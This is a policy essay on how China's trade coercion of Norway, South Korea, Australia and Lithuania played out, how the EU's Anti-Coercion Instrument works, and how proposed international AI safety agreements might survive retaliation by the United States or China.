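The Norwegian Nobel Committee, which is independent of the government, gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. China froze talks on a trade agreement and introduced slow veterinary checks on salmon. Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from 92% in 2010 to 29% in 2013, according to The Local's *Salmon sales plummet as China punishes Norway* (2013).

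The national loss was much smaller. Kolstad (2016), in *Too big to fault?*, compared Norway's exports to China with those of a "synthetic Norway", a weighted average of countries that had resembled it before the prize. From 2011 to 2013 the sanctions cost Norway between $780 million and $1.3 billion in direct exports, of which fish made up $125 million to $176 million. Even the higher total is less than 0.3% of Norway's exports in those years. Some salmon probably still reached Chinese buyers through neighbouring Vietnam, where Norway's exports soared as direct sales to China fell, according to SalmonBusiness' *SalMar and Sekkingstad have been linked to salmon smuggling in China*.

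Norway made concessions all the same. Kolstad found that Norway voted with China more often on human rights at the United Nations in the year after the prize, though not in later years. Its leaders declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014. To restore relations in December 2016, Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests". FoodNavigator-Asia's *Norway urges Beijing to set aside Nobel anger* (2017) reported that salmon exports had hardly recovered ten months later.

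In July 2016, South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China feared that the system's radar could be used to monitor its territory. It stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land for the system. The Hyundai Research Institute in Seoul estimated in 2017 that the dispute would cost South Korea about $7.5 billion that year, or 0.5% of its national income, and cost China 0.01% of its own. The United States criticised the pressure but compensated nobody. In October 2017, a new South Korean government said that it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with Washington and Tokyo into an alliance. China then began to relax the restrictions, having won limits on South Korea's future policy even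 though the existing battery stayed.

Australia conceded the least. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put tariffs of 80.5% on Australian barley and up to 218% on Australian wine, and stopped most purchases of Australian coal. In September 2021 the Australian treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion in a year, while sales of the same goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. The difference is about 0.05% of national income. Frydenberg had reason to play down the damage, and rising coal prices inflated the second figure, but producers had clearly found many other buyers.

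The government Australia elected in 2022 softened its tone toward China and suspended Australia's complaints at the World Trade Organization (WTO) while China reviewed the tariffs. China dropped the barley tariffs in August 2023 and the wine tariffs in March 2024. Australia had meanwhile kept its ban on Huawei's 5G equipment and agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain.

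### Lithuania's second thoughts

Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius in November 2021. Most such offices use "Taipei" in their names instead, which Beijing finds easier to tolerate. China downgraded diplomatic relations and blocked Lithuanian goods at customs. Lithuania's direct exports to China fell 80% in the first ten months of 2022.

China had been buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, so it also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. That drew Germany into the dispute, since German carmakers bought such parts and sold heavily in China. The European Commission brought a WTO case, suspended it two years later and let it lapse. It also allowed Lithuania to lend €130 million to affected companies. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme.

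Lithuania kept the name for almost five years. But the government that took office in the summer of 2026 wanted to restore relations with China as quickly as possible, according to Valiūnas (2026), in *Lithuania wants to normalise ties with China. Does that mean divorcing Taiwan?* In September the foreign ministry gave the head of the Taiwanese office an informal document asking for a new name by 1 October. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian ministry urges Taiwan to rename Vilnius office* (2026) reported that the ministry offered investment and tax talks in return. Taiwan refused. On 1 December a presidential adviser said Lithuania did not want to close the office but called a new name "a very small matter", according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania says Taiwan office can stay under a new name* (2026). The president and prime minister have discussed acting without Taiwan's consent.

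The decision is contested in Lithuania, where the leader of the Liberals would not rule out seeking the foreign minister's impeachment over a name change (Daily Baltic, *Taiwanese office in Vilnius says it will not change its name*, 2026). A name change also might not satisfy China. In *Lithuania reportedly seeks Taiwan island office renaming* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, Zhao quotes an expert who said that words alone would not mend the relationship.

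Lost trade does not seem to fully explain the change, since the worst losses came in 2022. Some Lithuanian politicians were also disappointed by the reward for holding out, as Taiwanese investment has grown but remains modest, according to the country's economy ministry. China has had no diplomats in Lithuania since May 2025. Partners who want a target to keep resisting may have to support it for years after the first shock.

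### Why some exporters lost more than others

Australia could easily sell its coal and barley elsewhere because both are standard goods with a world market. After China stopped buying Australian coking coal, its purchases of American coking coal rose about tenfold in 2021. Australia could then sell to some of the customers that American mines no longer supplied.

Wine was harder to sell elsewhere. Australian wineries had built brands for Chinese drinkers, and their sales to mainland China fell from more than A$1 billion in 2020 to A$29 million in 2021. Sales to other countries did not make up the loss. South Korea's tourist trade did not replace its lost Chinese visitors either. Visits from China and total foreign visits both fell by 3.9 million in 2017. Lotte could not move its Chinese supermarkets to another country, and sold them.

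China also spared goods it needed. South Korea's exports to China rose by 14% in 2017, led by memory chips, and Chinese steelmakers kept buying Australian iron ore throughout the dispute. Countries that sell China something essential can therefore suffer badly in a few sectors while their total exports grow.

ASML would have a mixture of these problems. It could sell many new machines to factories elsewhere, but it couldn't move a service contract for a machine in Shanghai. And finding new buyers doesn't help a manufacturer that has lost its supplies, as Japanese companies have since January 2026.

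### How the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The Lithuanian case persuaded the EU to adopt its Anti-Coercion Instrument in 2023. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), coercion means applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member adopt, change or drop a particular act. A fine on an AI developer would be such an act, so the instrument could protect the EU's enforcement of its own AI rules. There are four steps:

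1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where member governments vote, to confirm the finding. This takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council should normally decide within 10 weeks.
3. The Commission asks the other government to stop and offers talks, which can include mediation or international adjudication. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
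4. The Commission puts countermeasures to a committee of member states. If the committee reaches no opinion, the Commission cannot adopt the draft, though it can amend it or go to an appeal committee. Adopted measures normally take effect within three months, which gives the other side a last chance to back down.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment, banking or patent protection. They must not exceed the harm to the EU. This range is useful against the United States, which sells Europe a lot of software and financial services, which tariffs on goods don't cover.

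If every stage took the maximum time normally allowed, the EU would need about 15 months to respond. The finding of coercion alone could take more than six months, about twice as long as the worst of the 2025 rare-earth shortage lasted. The regulation allows faster action, but only if governments want it.

### Why the EU has not used it

By early December 2026, the EU had never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Members came closest to using it against the United States, their main ally. In July 2025, when President Trump threatened a 30% tariff on European goods, France urged the Commission to prepare the instrument, and Germany became more open to the idea. The two sides agreed on a 15% tariff before the EU took any formal step. That November, the United States demanded digital concessions in return for relief from steel tariffs. According to Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses*, this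 was coercion, and the EU could have answered it with the instrument.

The debate returned in January 2026, when Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries that opposed American plans for Greenland. President Macron called for using the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within a week. European resolve may have contributed to this, but share prices had also fallen and NATO was negotiating with Washington over Arctic security. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* still described the instrument as untested.

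Not every hostile tariff counts as coercion. Washington's official reason for the 15% tariff it proposed on EU goods in November 2026 is industrial overcapacity. 冯 reported that Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, said the real purpose was to extract more concessions. To use the instrument, the Commission would have to identify the policy that Washington wanted Europe to change.

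The MATCH Act would fit the definition better, because it would threaten Dutch trade to obtain a specific Dutch export rule. The EU would also have to consider whether the United States had an internationally recognised concern and had seriously tried to negotiate, and the United States could claim both.

Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that the instrument is strong enough but political will is lacking. Schaupp's longer GTPO paper, *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, gives a reason for the hesitation. It lists 27 publicly known episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest directly affected only seven members, so to reach the required 15 votes, at least eight others would have had to support a finding that might expose them to retaliation. Twelve members do not appear in the data, so even if every targeted government voted together,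 they would only just reach 15.

GTPO proposes letting the Commission make the finding on its own, while member states keep control over countermeasures. Governments should have less reason to fear a finding, because it imposes no penalty on the other country. But a coercing state could still retaliate against a finding alone, and governments that expected this might pressure the Commission instead of voting against the finding.

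### Cha's plan for a joint threat

The political scientist Victor Cha (2023) suggests a more ambitious approach in *Collective Resilience*, in which states that China has coerced promise to retaliate together if it coerces any of them again. They would threaten to withhold goods that China buys mostly from them. The threat is meant to deter coercion, so if it works, nobody has to carry it out.

Under the main threshold, China counts as highly dependent on a good if more than 70% of its imports of that good come from the countries concerned. Past targets sold China more than $46 billion of such goods a year, including about $13 billion of goods for which the share was above 90%. Together, these goods make up less than 2% of China's goods imports, which total about $2.7 trillion a year, but some of them are hard to replace.

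The figures probably overstate the group's leverage, because a share of imports doesn't show whether China could make the good itself or do without it. If Clayton and colleagues are right that near-complete control matters most, the $13 billion is a better guide than the $46 billion. But the threshold leaves out Australian iron ore, since Australia supplies only about 60% of China's imports. Interrupting that supply would hurt Chinese steelmakers badly, though it would also hurt Australia.

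Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, which introduces a 2026 book by Cha and co-authors, says that they collected more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals. Financial News (2026) reported that the targets included 18 countries and 470 companies over 25 years. These numbers show that coercion is common, but they don't measure how often it works. Drezner objects that most countries China targeted have not changed their alignment in any major way and have offered mainly symbolic concessions. Australia's case supports this view. The cases of Norway and South Korea support it only partly, because a promise about future missile defence is more than symbolic.

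Cha's plan would be awkward for the countries that control chips because they already withhold the most advanced lithography machines and AI chips from China, so they can't threaten to withhold them. They could threaten to stop servicing older machines, unless the MATCH Act or a similar rule had already ended that servicing. A government has to choose between using a chokepoint to slow China's AI development and saving it as a threat to protect its partners.

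### Stockpiles, payments and emergency buyers

Other forms of help make coercion less painful without threatening the coercing state. The G7 countries set up a coordination platform against economic coercion at their Hiroshima summit in 2023. They promised to share early warnings, consult one another and, where appropriate, support the targets. The platform has no fund and does not oblige members to act, so countries can easily join it and then ignore it. One member, the United States, now threatens several of the others with tariffs.

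Shared stockpiles are the best answer to a short supply cutoff. The International Energy Agency has relied on them since the oil crisis of the 1970s. Most of its members must hold oil equal to 90 days of net imports, and they can release it together. Minerals take up much less space than oil. If each car needs $5 of scarce rare earths, a year's supply for the EU's roughly 11 million new cars would cost about $55 million. But factories need particular alloys and magnets, so the stockpile would cost more and be harder to manage. It would also help only with shortages that governments foresee. In April 2020, according to ECFR's *Tough trade*, China threatened to cut the Netherlands off from critical medical supplies when nearly every country was short of them.

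A compensation fund could cover losses that other buyers don't make up. In December 2026, the Commission plans to present a "solidarity mechanism" for members that face coercion. Chen (2026), in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China*, cited a Bloomberg report that the mechanism would need money while governments were already quarrelling over the EU's next long-term budget. Compensation need not be large when the trade affected is on the Australian or Lithuanian scale, but the gas crisis cost Europe more than €500 billion. A fund would need a limit on payouts, and a coercing state could try to cause losses above that limit.

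Compensation also reduces a company's reason to diversify. If taxpayers cover the loss, a winery might as well keep selling to one country. *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance* (Wolf, 2026) therefore recommends paying workers or households in the affected regions instead of investors.

Partners can also open their markets to the target's goods. Taiwan did this on a small scale when it bought about 20,000 bottles of Lithuanian rum bound for China. The EU did it on a much larger scale when it suspended tariffs on Ukrainian goods after Russia's invasion in 2022. Within a year, Polish and other farmers were complaining about cheap Ukrainian grain, and several governments banned imports of it. A market-access promise would be safer if it specified the goods and quantities in advance.

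### When partners profit from the target's loss

Norway's competitors benefited when China punished it. Scotland gained access to the Chinese salmon market in January 2011, and by 2015 even the tiny Faroe Islands were selling China more salmon than Norway was. American coal mines and farmers also benefited from Australia's dispute with China.

Wolf found the same incentive in a trade model based on data for 2022. In the model, China restricts its exports of high-tech equipment to the EU to force a political concession, and the EU can give in or respond. If the EU responds alone with the same kind of restriction, it loses more income than China does, and its trading partners gain slightly. If the partners join in, China's losses come much closer to Europe's, and coercion is worthwhile in fewer situations. But the partners then lose income too, so the EU would have to compensate them or promise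 them the same protection.

An agreement not to take over a target's customers makes sense for specialised goods such as Micron's memory chips, because the coercing state then has to go without. For standard commodities, it could backfire. If American mines had refused to sell more coal to China during its dispute with Australia, they would have competed with Australian mines for customers in India and Japan. The dispute would then have hurt both China and Australia more. For such goods, letting trade rearrange itself and compensating the target for its remaining losses is probably better.

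### Would anyone carry out a joint threat?

Under Cha's plan, a Japanese exporter could be asked to give up sales to China because Beijing had punished Lithuania. The Japanese government would anger a company at home and gain little from helping Lithuania, and Beijing would know this. As in the example of pooled costs, helping is worthwhile mainly for governments that expect to be punished next.

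A smaller threat would be easier to believe. Members could choose a few goods for each level of coercion, agree in advance to compensate the exporters, and pass laws that start the process automatically. Wolf adds that members needn't retaliate with the same type of measure used against them. In the model, EU tariffs on simple Chinese industrial goods hurt China more than Europe, because China depends on Europe to buy its surplus production. These tariffs also deter China better than limits on European high-tech exports do.

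The model can't show whether such threats would escalate. It assumes that China and the EU know each other's limits and that each acts only once, so China either succeeds or never tries. Real governments misjudge each other. In April 2025, the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other to 145% and 125%, respectively, in less than two weeks, then cut them sharply in May after both had felt the damage. Supporters of joint threats can cite the settlement as evidence, while opponents can cite how quickly the dispute grew.

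Beijing may also respond before partners have done anything. In November 2026 it threatened retaliation while the EU was still only considering a "kill-switch" to protect its market, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). Katada (2026) argues that retaliation does not cure lopsided dependence, and favors diversifying and widening trade networks instead. Diversifying is safer, and Japan's experience with light rare earths shows that it can work. But it is too slow to help a country that China coerces next month, because new refineries take time to build.

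The defensive tools carry much less risk of escalation. Beijing might resent a mineral stockpile or a loan to a Lithuanian laser maker, but neither harms a Chinese company. Governments can also set up these tools without agreeing on who is guilty of coercion, a question EU members have so far avoided voting on. But the tools don't penalize the coercing state for trying again.

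## How would proposed AI agreements withstand retaliation?

Norway, South Korea, Australia and Lithuania had to improvise their responses after China punished them. No binding AI safety agreement exists yet, so governments that negotiate one could prepare for retaliation in advance. Researchers have drafted several plans, and they disagree most about who should lead.

Three plans address superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under one, middle powers would act without waiting for the United States or China. These are countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which matter to the AI industry but can't match either superpower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two superpowers lead together. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research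 Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, advises middle powers to support the United States and ask for access to its best AI in return.

| | Middle-power coalition | MIRI's agreement | Support for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Countries other than the US and China | The US and China | The US, with allied help |
| What it limits | Dangerous AI research anywhere | Large training runs, chip clusters, some research | Nothing at first |
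| Pressure on those who refuse | Trade limits, rising to full isolation | No AI chips, then sanctions or force | A threat to supply China instead |
| Likeliest retaliator | The US and China | Either leader | China, or the US if allies turn to China |

### A coalition without the superpowers

The middle-power plan aims to push countries into a system of checks like the one MIRI proposes. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the system and stop importing AI services from them. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would tighten the export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

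The agreement would state in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose the penalty at the same time. A superpower would then know what to expect. The plan is also intended to make any retaliation fall on all the members together.

Obligations would begin once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and Japan would pass the output test, with about 22%, but they have only 7% of the world's people. They would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh, to pass the population test. Most of these countries have little to withhold from the AI industry and much to lose from American tariffs. A coalition could also pass both tests without South Korea or Taiwan, which matter far more to chipmaking.

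The delay is meant to let governments sign without immediately provoking a superpower. But the shipping framework broke down at this same stage, before any country had to apply it.

One critic objected that Washington can press members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early. A co-author of the plan agreed that the first version had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the earlier example with five members, a state facing the whole threat alone would stay only if the penalty exceeded 8. But a government that foresaw this would have little reason to join, and imposing the penalty would also reduce its partners' trade. If the members shared the damage, the same state would stay without any penalty.

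The paper's other reply is more convincing. The coalition would need leaders who really believe in the danger, including the danger that one superpower permanently dominates everyone else. A government that expects to lose its independence anyway is hard to bribe or frighten.

### What middle powers could withhold

If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all joined, the coalition would control the most advanced lithography machines, the mirrors and lasers inside them, many chipmaking chemicals, most high-bandwidth memory and nearly all advanced fabrication. It would lack Nvidia's designs, most chip-design software, the leading AI models and the largest cloud services, which are mainly American. China would still control most refined gallium and rare earths. Several members, especially Taiwan, would also depend on American military protection.

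Controlling a chokepoint may give less leverage than it seems to. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–2024 talks on ASML's machines. Washington could have imposed its own rules on ASML from the start. The officials gave several reasons why it waited, mainly that it wanted to keep good relations with allies. None of the Americans mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation. ASML depends on American parts, software and a US government licence, so a Dutch cutoff would have wrecked ASML's business.

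Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only under three conditions: the superpower can't easily replace what the middle power withholds, the superpower would lose more from a cutoff, and the middle power can survive whatever the superpower does next. A coalition would meet the first condition more easily than the Netherlands did alone, but the third would still be hard to meet. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says Washington might respond to even a modest joint effort with licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or tariffs on chips and chipmaking tools.

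The threat of the harshest penalty is also hard to believe, since the EU would lose its largest export market if it completely isolated the United States. Even according to the plan, a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept complete isolation in the hope of winning outright.

### If the United States and China lead

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes serious risk. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to move into a declared facility, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster below the size limit could not train a banned model quickly.

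Members would have 120 days to find, register and move their clusters. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, according to MIRI's *Summary*, and members would restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train.

A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for an explanation within five days, and then for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. A violator could lose its chips or face sanctions. The draft allows trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans against both members and outsiders and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on their AI facilities. Members would promise not to retaliate for such actions if they were necessary and proportionate.

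MIRI argues that its proposed agreement could work without universal membership. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips, and the ones they had would wear out. Members would bar AI services from countries outside the agreement so that less careful companies couldn't undercut their own. Members would also get access to shared computing, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both superpowers paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want the rules enforced everywhere.

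The argument is strong for hardware, but it weakens with time. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²³ in four years, well below the ban's threshold. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this, but research is harder to check than a data centre, and the restrictions would not bind scientists in countries that stayed out of the agreement.

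### When a leader retaliates or leaves

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which can act only by consensus. Each could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, a finding against itself and any sanctions the council might call for. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took the idea of short-notice inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, each superpower would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to catch violations by the other, and then decide alone how to respond.

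A leading state could also use the agreement to punish another member over an unrelated dispute. Training runs between the two thresholds need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. China could hold up a Japanese company's translation model over a remark about Taiwan, much as it now holds up mineral exports. Japan could complain only to a council on which China has a veto.

The two leaders would also pay the regular budget. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the director-general of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. The United States paid 22% of the organisation's budget. The members feared for that budget and dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

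A country leaving MIRI's proposed agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms might restrain a small country, but nobody could easily impose them on the United States, which has far more AI computing power than China. If the United States left and kept its chips, China would have strong reason to leave too. If China left, the remaining members could still deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as they largely do now, but it would keep its existing chips and continue making its own.

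Both superpowers would have reasons to stay in the agreement. Each can badly hurt the other, as they found in the autumn of 2025, and each would know that leaving would restart the race. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as that of the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but says such coalitions last only as long as the threat. In the paper's scenario, one superpower is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other merely has doubts. The doubtful one would probably leave first, when a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs made staying harder to justify.

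Scher and colleagues don't expect the superpowers to sign all this at once. They outline a path that starts with a joint declaration and research on verification. The superpowers would then set up secure communication channels, make yearly confidential disclosures about the most dangerous systems and give advance notice of large training runs before agreeing to binding limits. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 resemble parts of the early stages, but neither government has promised disclosures or notices.

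Under a later, less demanding proposal, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in both countries could keep building larger systems, so the country in the lead would give up less by staying in the agreement. But inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to judge how fast each side was moving.

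### Trading support for access

Forethought worries instead that American companies will develop superintelligence and leave other countries powerless. It advises middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China, and to host data centres and invest in AI companies so that the United States has reason to keep supplying them. Under this plan, if the United States refused, they would turn to China and ultimately threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment.

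The plan itself imposes no limits. Forethought hopes that middle powers that still have some strength could later demand a slowdown, but thinks the United States might refuse. It also warns that alerting those countries to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner.

A supplier can quickly withdraw the access that these countries would be bargaining for. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls.

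Turning to China could also bring American retaliation. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter saying that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover groups unrelated to China, and a middle-power safety coalition could be one. Allies that openly help Washington against China, however, risk the kind of pressure China is now putting on Japan.

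Advisers to middle powers disagree about how openly these countries should use their chokepoints. Brookings thinks treating them as weapons would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe could use its chokepoints to deter both superpowers and lead a coalition of middle powers. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints in exchange for access to frontier AI. Nobody has properly tried this, but it would at least make it harder for Washington to make a separate deal with the Netherlands.

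### How two treaties drew in outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect, according to UNEP's *Article 4*, and later stopped exporting to them. The treaty also provided for a ban on products containing the chemicals. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) explains that such rules give countries a reason to join and keep outsiders from benefiting from efforts they don't share.

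The Montreal Protocol began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and had universal membership by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. It could take effect only when countries with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. An equivalent test for AI would count countries' shares of chips or chipmaking tools, which the middle-power plan's 20% thresholds do not measure.

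Cheap substitutes made the trade threat much easier to carry out, because countries had little reason to start a trade war over the right to keep using CFCs. A refrigerator maker could comply by changing its coolant, and chemical companies could sell the replacement. Electronics firms used another CFC to clean circuit boards, and some found they could do without it. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. The OECD's *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol* looked at six Asian economies, including South Korea and Taiwan, and found that quantity limits were highly effective in reducing CFC use.

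For some purposes, there are substitutes for the most powerful AI. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, so the limits might barely affect a hospital. But a government that wants a decisive military advantage has no substitute, and it is also the government most able to retaliate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, restricts trade in chemicals that have civilian uses but could also go into weapons. From 2000, it banned members from trading one group of these chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies warned the Senate that staying out of the treaty could put about $600 million a year in sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and China joined the same week. The US government had negotiated the treaty and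 had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so trade was only one of its reasons for joining. But the trade rules led the chemical industry to advocate joining, even though it would face inspections.

Trade limits seem to help more generally, since environmental treaties that contain them tend to gain more members and amendments, but countries may put such limits mostly into treaties they already take seriously. Membership also doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

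### Which rules, and for whom?

If negotiators limited an AI agreement to preventing disasters and left out trade advantages and military rivalry, other governments would have less to gain from destroying it. In June 2026 Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that export controls aimed at particular states weaken the four international groups that coordinate controls on weapons technology. The groups' rules apply to every buyer and are based on shared security reasons. When the United States uses its export controls to bargain in trade talks, or China uses its own to punish Japan, other states have less reason to trust that any control is about safety.

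The ozone treaty's trade ban singled out countries, as the American chip controls single out China, but any country could escape the ban by joining the treaty. China has no similar way to escape the chip controls. An AI agreement could copy another of the ozone treaty's rules, which let members trade with a non-member that met the same limits. This might suit Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips but can't join most treaties. MIRI suggests a similar solution, based on the nuclear inspections that Taiwan already accepts.

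Neutral rules have drawbacks. Russia belongs to three of the four groups and has been blocking additions to their control lists, while the allies adopted their 2023 chip controls outside those groups. American politicians who support the chip controls for military reasons would also be reluctant to give them up for a safety treaty.

Equal obligations would address China's complaint that American rules are one-sided, and would make jointly designed checks such as chip location verification easier to accept. But the country that is ahead would give up more under an equal limit on training, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. An agreement may not need equal obligations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. The others accepted unequal rules partly because the treaty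 promised them civilian nuclear technology.

### Paying members and answering threats

Compensation agreed in advance makes it harder for a retaliator to isolate one member. The ozone treaty is a partial precedent. In 1990 its members set up a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries comply, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But that money paid for new equipment at a fairly predictable cost, while the cost of retaliation has no natural limit. Governments have been unwilling to promise unlimited sums, as Belgium found with Euroclear. MIRI's draft offers payments to chip owners but sets up no fund for members that suffer retaliation.

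A fixed fund could still be worth having. It would cover losses from small, targeted punishments, which are the easiest way to get a single member to leave. The retaliator would then have to decide whether to escalate to measures that do more harm to its own economy.

Automatic penalties, like those in the middle-power plan, don't depend on a vote in which a frightened government might hold back. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument requires such votes, and the EU has never used it. A superpower would also have less reason to lobby individual members if none of them could stop the penalty. But evidence about secret AI research is often ambiguous, and a penalty triggered by mistake could start a trade war. If members automate only the mildest steps, such as withholding new chips, they can easily reverse a mistake. Sanctions and anything involving force need a human decision, even if that makes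 the threat less certain.

### Making members want to stay

Governments are less likely to leave an agreement under threat from another state if leaving would hurt them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, but they also mention stronger options. The superpowers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

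Such mechanisms would work even against a superpower, but they would also be powerful tools for retaliation. A government could switch off a rival's data centres over a dispute about Taiwan, and hackers might be able to do the same. China reacted strongly to the suspicion of a hidden switch in Nvidia's H20. Strict exit terms also make governments slower to join. Diplomatic and economic penalties alone may not be enough, since North Korea left the nuclear treaty and built its weapons despite heavy sanctions.

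Members that benefit every year have less reason to leave. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that freer trade was associated with faster ratification of amendments to the ozone treaty. An AI agreement could offer shared computing, tested models and help with security. Benefits are also less likely than penalties to provoke retaliation.

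Offers of access to a coalition's AI work only if members can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Brookings notes that Chinese developers already give away models close to the frontier, which users can run at very low cost. As long as that continues, a country outside the agreement could do without the coalition's AI for most purposes. The offer would be worth much more if China joined and applied the same limits to the models its developers release.
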